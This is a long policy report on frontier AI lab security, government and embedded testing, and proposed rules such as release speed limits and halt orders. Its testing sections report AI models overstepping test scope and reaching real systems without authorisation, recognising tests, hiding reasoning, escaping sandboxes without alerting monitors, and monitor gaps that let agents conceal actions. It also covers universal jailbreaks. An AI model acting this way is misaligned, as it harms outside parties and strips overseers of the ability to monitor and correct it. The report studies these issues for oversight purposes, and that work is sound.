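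A lab that wants clearances has to appoint security officers, sort its information by sensitivity and submit to government checks. Its employees give up a good deal of privacy. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says some labs might not want the governance that traditional defence companies are subject to.

US law also limits how a lab can vet its staff. A company cannot apply for a clearance just to protect its own product. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally because the company needs secret information for government work. Clearances are generally for US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. A lab could run stricter checks of its own, but employment law forbids it to reject people for their national origin unless the job has official security requirements. Gekker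 and colleagues therefore suggest a lighter investigation, using parts of the clearance process, for staff who handle model weights but no government secrets. This would need clearer legal authority.

Vetting mainly identifies people whom a foreign service might recruit, while counter-intelligence looks for those it has already recruited. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted saw human spying as the most urgent threat to a lab's research secrets. Government officers can teach staff how foreign recruiters work, warn the lab about a particular contact and investigate a suspect. The lab has to report suspicious approaches, monitor the use of its systems and reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A lab may generally monitor its own computers, and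 the FBI may investigate espionage. But agents normally need a court order to intercept an employee's private communications, even if the lab has asked for their help.

Government specialists can also test the lab's defences by attacking them, which is a separate service from testing what the model can do. They have tools and knowledge of foreign methods that private testers lack. Gekker and colleagues think that nearly continuous exercises may be worth more than occasional ones, and that attackers and defenders should work together so that the defenders learn immediately from each successful attack. The lab has to show officials its weak points and keep the officials' methods secret. The legal side is fairly simple, because breaking into a company's computers is generally lawful with the company's permission. The contract should say what the specialists may attack and what they may do with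 their findings, because an intelligence agency might have its own uses for a previously unknown flaw in common software.

A spy may also tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Intelligence agencies can warn a lab about a compromised supplier and help it check important hardware, but they need to know what the lab buys and from whom. The lab can make most of these changes voluntarily, while legal requirements are likely to come through government contracts. For example, one proposal for the 2026 defence authorisation act concerned supply chains and insider threats at companies that sell AI to the Department of Defense.

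Better hardware would leave fewer things to check. Gekker and colleagues propose a sealed, tamper-proof module that stores the weights and does all the model's computing. Current standards for tamper resistance do not explicitly cover state attackers. Leading firms estimate that developing protection against them would take 18 months to four years.

The most ambitious request is for a secure site. The US Department of Energy already guards nuclear materials and secret weapons data, and Gekker and colleagues consider its national laboratories a natural place to start. The department's early AI partnerships have been for scientific research, so hosting the development of a commercial frontier model would go much further. The AI lab would get guards, hardened buildings and counter-intelligence support, but it would have to follow the site's rules on who may enter and what may leave. Those rules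 could give officials control over access to the model.

Finally, a government can threaten to punish theft, for example with economic sanctions. A lab cannot make this threat itself, though it can contribute evidence after an attack. Gekker and colleagues observe that the United States has not clearly committed to responding if another state steals a private lab's weights.

### Who should pay

*AI Security Priorities* is an attempt to set an agenda for the whole field, based on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society. It describes five kinds of public-private partnership:

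- **Infrastructure:** the partners develop secure computing sites.
- **Knowledge-sharing:** government specialists test the lab's defences and explain what they find.
- **Research:** the partners support long-term work, such as advanced cryptography, that companies have too little reason to fund.
- **Regulatory:** officials set security standards that are demanding but technically feasible.
- **Financial:** the government pays part of the cost through grants or subsidies.

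The main principle for sharing costs is that a company should not pay a disproportionate amount for measures that chiefly protect the nation. Each extra layer of security costs more than the last, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not the lab's customers. The government could therefore fund shared sites, offer tax relief or promise to buy from labs that reach a verified security level. Gekker and colleagues also want clear rules about who decides on standards and spending, with independent audits so that neither side dominates. They recommend commitments that can survive a change of administration, since reaching SL5 would take longer than a presidential term.

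One objection to public funding is that the lab created the danger. The owner of an American nuclear plant pays for its guards, even though the whole neighbourhood benefits, and a lab's weights may be worth billions of dollars to its shareholders. A security requirement for every frontier lab would address the worry about competitors without a subsidy, at least within one country. Gekker and colleagues include this option, and Amodei asked in June for mandatory security standards. Public money is easier to justify for things a lab cannot buy, such as counter-intelligence, and for research all labs can use.

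Three of the agenda's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. This conflict of interest doesn't justify dismissing the agenda, but a government should get a second opinion before paying for more testing.

### Secrecy, safety research and outside scrutiny

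Security strict enough to stop a state could make the model less safe in other ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what the highest level of security for research secrets would require. Staff would work in isolated compartments, and nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments could also work in another. They could not work on these secrets from home, their travel would be restricted, and the lab might provide living quarters on site. Even one security level lower, the lab would review staff publications and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside computers.

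This would hinder alignment researchers, who need to experiment on the most capable models and compare results with other teams. It would hinder independent evaluators even more, because each one embedded in a lab is another person who might leak information, and a lab that wanted to avoid criticism could use security as an excuse to keep them out.

The experts in the study largely agreed that strict security was needed and that it was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

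A made-up example shows how close the decision can be. Suppose a lab has a nine-month lead, the top of Greenblatt's range, and strict security slows its safety research by a fifth, which loses it the equivalent of 1.8 months of work. A theft halfway through would wipe out the remaining 4.5 months of its lead. Even perfect security would save research time on average only if the chance of such a theft would otherwise be above 40%. The argument for strict security therefore depends heavily on the harm a thief could do with the model.

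Most work with a model does not require the ability to copy its weights, so there are ways to reduce the conflict. RAND recommends restricted software interfaces that let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. This should work well for tests of a model's behaviour, but it is probably less convenient for people who study its internal workings, who may need to extract a lot of data. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about whether limits on the flow of data would hinder legitimate work.

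A lab can protect its weights more strictly than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that adopts level 4 for weights and level 2 for research secrets, which places little burden on staff. Safety researchers could then still talk to colleagues elsewhere. But a rival that steals the lab's algorithms can catch up faster without taking any weights. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

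Strict security also contributes directly to safety. A network that makes it hard for a spy to steal the weights also makes it hard for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. After the break-in at Hugging Face, this is a practical reason for safety researchers to accept some inconvenience.

Gekker and colleagues argue that a company's wish to protect its secrets should not let it veto scrutiny by outside assessors. They suggest tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail, and assessors with security clearances. Like Kwon and Casper, they cite resident nuclear inspectors, at least two of whom work full-time at every operating US reactor site. Nuclear plants also have serious secrets to protect, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse inspection.

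Cleared assessors are still less independent than they look, because the government decides who gets a clearance and could favour people unlikely to embarrass it. Foreign experts may not qualify at all. A lab can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which conclusions assessors may publish, and by admitting assessors from more than one organisation.

Employees who want to report a danger need protection as well. The monitoring that catches a spy can also catch someone who talks to a journalist. Much of what the public knows about the labs' strongest internal models comes from insiders who spoke to Axios in November. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards. At levels 4 and 5, where surveillance is much closer, those channels should lead to someone outside the company.

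## Testing the system with government knowledge and outside evaluators

A lab that has secured its model against theft still has to find out how dangerous the model is. The leading labs test for this themselves, but a government can add classified knowledge about weapons, people with experience of real cyberattacks, and testers with no financial stake in the model's release.

### What a government can add

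To learn whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to compare its answers with correct ones, which are secret. US law treats even weapons designs that a private person works out independently as secret, so a lab can't just hire physicists to write an answer key. Officials with the right clearances can make the comparison, and they can also help the lab without revealing the secrets. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, announced a filter they had developed together to tell dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

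Much of the biology and chemistry relevant to weapons is in public textbooks and journals. Governments' knowledge from old weapons programmes is largely practical, such as which steps tend to fail and why. A tester needs this knowledge to tell whether a model solves the difficult part of the problem or only repeats the easy part fluently. However, if a lab's staff have no clearances, they may learn only that the model helps with a step that officials aren't allowed to name, which makes the fault hard to fix.

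For testing a model's hacking ability, experience matters more than secret documents. Someone who has broken into defended networks, or driven intruders out of them, can judge whether a model that solves puzzles would succeed against a real target. According to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, experts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI.

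UK AISI also attacks the safeguards meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. Its staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The companies use these findings to repair their safeguards.

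Government testers are also independent of the lab's commercial interest. A lab's own testers work for a company that may lose money with each week of delay, and a private evaluator may be hoping for another contract from the lab. But officials have other reasons to be lenient. UK AISI needs the labs' cooperation to get access to their models, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements". A government that wants its own AI industry to win may also not want a bad result.

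### One test from agreement to response

UK AISI's 2026 test of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows how such a test works and how it can go wrong.

The lab and the testers first need an access agreement that settles which version of the model the testers get, how long they have, and who may see or publish the results. In the United States, a voluntary federal framework provides for such access before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on models for general release. A version without those safeguards is the right one to test if the worry is a thief with a copy of the weights or a customer with a good jailbreak, but the results will exaggerate what an ordinary customer could do.

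The next step is the threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, for what purpose and with what resources. UK AISI assumed an attacker with the usual tools, including the internet, so it gave the model internet access. It then set a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Such a challenge is easy to score because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't.

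A model may behave differently each time it tries the same task, so testers repeat the task. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs, using a simulated target network and a real internet connection. In nine of them, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August. The test was meant to measure the model's ability, but the most important finding was about alignment, because the model had not kept to its task.

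The testers, like the lab, had to respond. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor runs as they happen, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. The NCSC helped with this work. Most testing had resumed by 1 October. Anthropic published its own analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, alongside an independent report on UK AISI's website.

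More than eleven weeks passed between the first report and those analyses. A lab with a six-month lead would have used up almost half of that lead by waiting for a full explanation. The case also shows that a government test can harm outsiders, so a lab should ask how the testers will contain its model before handing it over.

### Danger, no danger found, and safety

A test can produce evidence of danger, no evidence of danger, or evidence of safety. People often mistake a lack of evidence of danger for evidence of safety, which can lead a lab to release a model too early.

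Evidence of danger is the easiest to get and interpret, because a single harmful act shows that a model is capable of it. The nine runs at UK AISI are evidence of this kind, although the model had its cyber safeguards off and an open internet connection. A lab could reasonably reply that it would never release the model in that form, but it would then need to show that the safeguards hold and that nobody can obtain the model without them.

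Finding no evidence of danger may just mean that the testers didn't look hard enough. A team that spent one hour attacking the newer generation of models would probably have found no universal jailbreak, though UK AISI found one within several hours. Testers can also miss a problem by doing too few runs. If all 43 runs of the capture-the-flag test had gone well, the testers could have been 95% confident only that the model misbehaved in fewer than about 7% of runs. A model that misbehaved once in a thousand runs would do so a thousand times a day if customers used it a million times a day, but the testers would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing it happen in 43 runs.

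Test results also depend on the software around the model. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model tools and manages its work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, warned in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Officials who test a model with a poor harness may therefore clear a system that becomes dangerous when someone writes a better harness. Solaiman also pointed out that repeating a test may require the model's weights. A government that wanted to repeat a test would then have to protect the weights as securely as the lab does.

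Testers' failure to find a danger is evidence of safety only if there is reason to think they would have found it if it were there. For example, if a model repeatedly fails at an easy step that every route to a weapon requires, even when experts do their best to help it, the model probably can't make the weapon. A comparable argument about alignment is much harder to find, because there is no single easy step that a misaligned model must fail.

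Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts this kind of argument. It claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that the company has missed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, so test results are only part of the argument. One limitation the company lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

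### When a model suspects a test

That limitation has become more serious since August. An early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. Their test would catch a misaligned model 80% of the time if the model behaved as it does in real use, and a well-aligned model always passes. A pass then reduces the probability of misalignment to about 2%. Now suppose that a misaligned model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests, and behaves well whenever it does. The test would catch it only about 3% of the time, and a pass would reduce the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 9.7%.

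This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a well-aligned model may do so and behave no differently. Repeated runs would help if the model's suspicion varied from run to run, but would help less if the other 4% were cases in which the model did not write its suspicion down.

When a model suspects a test, a failed result is more informative than a passed one, because the model still misbehaved. It may even behave worse if it thinks its surroundings aren't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. A model that often suspects a test might also mistake real systems for simulated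 ones in ordinary use, so testers cannot assume that suspicion always makes a model look safer than it is.

Testers can look for clues in the model's written reasoning, which often contains its plans, but those clues are becoming less reliable. UK AISI uses the word "monitorability" for the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. The institute then used its pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

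One experiment measured the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only those that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also work out that it is being tested, or plan something harmful, without producing any text for a monitor to read.

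In another experiment, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The experiment does not show how often models hide things without being told to.

UK AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute has not disclosed, did so in 32% of its attempts. These figures leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If all its other runs counted as attempts, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all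 runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Monitors still work in many cases, and UK AISI thinks they remain useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. This matters for release decisions because labs rely on monitoring to catch what their tests have missed. If models can both recognise tests and avoid monitors, the two protections may fail together. A lab that multiplies their failure rates as if they were independent would then underestimate the risk.

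### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators can get better evidence than evaluators who only examine the finished product, because they can watch how a lab trains and uses its models. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he wanted them to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as completed models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to employees. They may also see a model doing ordinary tasks, where there is less to suggest a test.

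The company has made some progress since September. On 18 September, it announced its partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation.

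The six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to EconoTimes, they can see and use roughly what the company's own risk assessors can. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance. Anthropic decides what falls within those categories.

Outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find an incident it had overlooked. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude got into real systems. Staff assembling material to share with METR later came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and the company found a fourth incident in them. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search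 found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident for longer without METR's request, although METR did not find it. Six people could check very few of the transcripts by hand, since covering them all would mean reading about 80 million each. Evaluators therefore have to use AI models to search the records, as Anthropic did, and those models may have faults of their own.

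Karpf criticised the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, but it is fair as a description of how they work, since both see internal records and talk to staff every day. However, METR can only publish, while a bank supervisor reports to an authority that can punish the bank.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR's conflicts of interest would probably require it to step aside under the rules for accountants.

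Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave, which would be embarrassing but lawful. The objection about staff is also reasonable, given the number of transcripts. METR's record on independence is better than its social ties might suggest, because it has publicly criticised Anthropic while relying on the company for access. Accenture raises a different question, since it makes money by helping businesses deploy AI. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic admits that there is no settled way to fund evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it.

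A government could pay outside evaluators from public money, guarantee their access and stop a company from dismissing them after a bad report. A lab that asks for this help is also asking for oversight, and some proposals would make such audits compulsory. Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

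### What METR could and could not establish

METR published two reviews in October, neither of which depended on the new arrangement at Anthropic.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but their best guess was that the claim was true as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. That reason for low risk will disappear as models improve.

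The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could not check the company's evidence themselves, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

METR's other review tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. The researchers examined how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could switch it off or get around it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. Another would in principle have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass safety restrictions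 and do anything the person running them could do. Only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring.

These findings are evidence of danger, but they do not show that any agent had exploited the weaknesses. Because the range is wide, METR could not tell whether the system missed one action in four or one in sixteen. OpenAI has since said that it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards. METR has not evaluated the fixes, so the public must rely on the company's claim.

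With fuller access to Anthropic, METR learned more but could publish less of the evidence. In November it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. But a lab that thinks it is still below the threshold may put off the precautions the warning should trigger.

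METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic explained that it made them because the information might speed up other AI developers. That reason is sensible, because a report meant to encourage caution should not help competitors go faster, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

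Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A lab could make readers less dependent on METR's judgement by asking a body such as CAISI or UK AISI to read the full version in confidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR's conclusions.

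## Rules that bind every developer and the power to stop a release

METR can publish what it finds at a lab, but it cannot make that lab or any other act on the findings. A law could require every lab to act, which is why a company might ask a government to regulate it.

Rules that bind every developer are attractive mainly because they also slow a lab's competitors. Suppose a lab has a three-month lead and delays its next model by six weeks, the length of Anthropic's recent delay. If it waits alone, it loses half its lead. A rule that makes its rivals wait six weeks too would preserve the lead and give everyone more time for safety work.

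Within one country, a rule that binds every developer removes the penalty for being more careful than the others. The lab's new products still arrive later, and developers in other countries need not wait. The penalty is real. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. Amodei does not intend Anthropic to stand alone while competitors pass it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), so the company's voluntary delays will probably stay short.

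### Disclosure, audits, licences and halt orders

A disclosure duty makes a company tell officials or the public what it knows. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and an account of their models' capabilities and risks. A company can obey such a law and still release a dangerous model, as long as it describes the danger honestly.

Under a compulsory audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. No American state requires one for frontier models yet. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July for a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Albert Ziegler, who evaluates unreleased models for the security company XBOW, told CNBC that evaluators can force a company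 to make an informed decision but have no veto, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026).

A licensing rule makes the company wait for a regulator's approval, while a power to issue halt orders lets it go ahead unless a regulator objects. American bank supervisors have powers like the latter. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that they can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. She also noted that some major banks have failed despite these powers.

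The difference between a licence and a halt order matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A lab that needs a licence then has to wait, while one that faces only a possible halt order can release the model. Tests of frontier models often don't settle whether they are safe, so the choice between a licence and a halt order could affect more release decisions than the wording of any safety standard.

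Licences also take more work to administer than halt orders. The regulator has to examine every model the law covers, including the harmless ones, and each day it takes delays a useful product. Halt orders let it concentrate on the few models that worry it, but they work poorly without disclosure duties or audits, because the regulator has to hear about those models in time.

### Amodei's five principles

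On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
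2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have access like that of employees.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

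The second principle differs most from current law, because a tester could stop a model that no customer would ever use. It also partly addresses Hill's complaint in September that Amodei's embedded evaluators would lack the legal authority of bank supervisors.

For the fifth principle, Amodei considered two methods. One limits the computing power that companies may spend on AI research and development. The other blocks the training or deployment of a model until its safeguards are good enough. CyberScoop reports that he is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under the second method, a lab that finishes its safety work early can proceed early, whereas a limit on computing power slows careful and careless labs alike. But the second method relies on officials being able to measure safety. If models behave well whenever they suspect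 a test, a lab could pass without adequate safeguards, while a limit on computing power would still hold it back.

Amodei suggested that new legislation could authorise a federal body to decide when a pause is warranted. CyberScoop calls this body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is presumably CAISI, renamed after President Trump ordered the government in September to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

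### What a 60 to 90 day wait would do

The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas and the easiest to put into numbers. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During the wait, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make later models more capable.

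The lab can keep using its previous model while it waits, so it loses only the extra research the new model would have made possible. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *T* days sets the lab back by *T* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| How much faster research would go with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
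| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore adds little delay while AI gives researchers modest help, but almost the full wait once AI does most of the research. That is a good property for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because the rule slows the process most when it is most dangerous.

Even so, the total delay may be small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If each generation doubled the speed of research, six 14-day waits would gain 42 days. The legal version would gain six to nine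 months, still less than the extra year that Karnofsky's imaginary lab wanted for alignment.

Six to nine months is also a large part of the American lead. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and he wants tighter export controls alongside the law. Without those controls or some agreement with China, a speed limit that applies only in the US could use up most of the lead that allows the country to slow down.

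A lab could also get around the rule. If the wait applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, the lab might train in many steps, each too small to count as significant. It might also describe capabilities research as safety research, and many experiments do serve both purposes. An official who sees only finished products could not detect either tactic, so enforcing the rule would depend on the embedded evaluators.

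### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people and requiring a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth, but the first goes beyond anything in his outline. If a lab could prove that its model was perfectly aligned and secure, Amodei's rules would let it keep building more capable ones. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender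 humanity's control over its future.

The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. They could still constrain the labs, just as a bank's lending limit constrains it every day even though the bank may lend more as its capital grows. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, is therefore too quick to conclude in a commentary on the proposal that this amounts to having no limits. But a regulator checks the bank's capital. OpenAI presents its limits as shared standards that every frontier lab should be willing to accept, and Downes would be right if the labs also decided when to loosen them.

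Any such limit needs a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI refers to perplexity, which usually describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 does about as well, on average, as if it were choosing the next word from eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, but better tools can make an AI agent more capable without changing the underlying model's perplexity. It is also hard to use perplexity to judge how far a model is from human ability, because language models have predicted text better than people for years, even while they were worse at most other things.

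OpenAI had addressed the government more directly in June, with a framework that proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework presents its obligations as a list, although they have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, a law can require evaluations of severe risks from the day it takes effect, but somebody first has to develop reliable tests and train people to run them. The same objection applies to Amodei's outline, because his testers would need a good deal of preparation before anyone could sensibly trust them to block a training run.

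### From the requests of 2023 to the White House Accord

The labs have made requests like these before. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. Later that month, he and two other OpenAI founders suggested an international inspectorate for superintelligence and an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* (2023) reports that they wanted strict rules only for the most powerful systems and warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". That July, Amodei told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release.

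The requests of 2026 are more specific about what happens inside a company than those of 2023, when the labs mostly discussed models as products or as distant superintelligence. Amodei now wants rules for the start of training, for internal use and for using one model to build another. OpenAI's proposals have become less dependent on government in one respect. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 clearly needed a state agency, while shared standards could exist without one.

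Developers that support regulation in general have not always supported particular bills. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models, and argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic suggested amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

The labs have obtained only a voluntary agreement from Washington. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.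 The accord sets no penalties and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

The accord has some value. Amodei notes that it recommends steps like his embedded evaluators to the whole industry, and a public promise makes it more embarrassing for a company to do nothing. But it does not solve the problem that leads a careful lab to ask for rules, because a signatory that quietly does less than the others saves money and time, and the others cannot make it do more. The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed up to. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said on the same day that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

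### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

By then, the US government had already forced a company to take its models off the market. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Amodei thought the government should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (10 June 2026).

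On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these events amount to licensing in practice.

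Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals. They are poorly suited to judging whether a product is safe for the public, but the government can impose them quickly. The Commerce Department can require an export licence without the public consultation that most new regulations need, and a company has little chance of overturning the decision in court.

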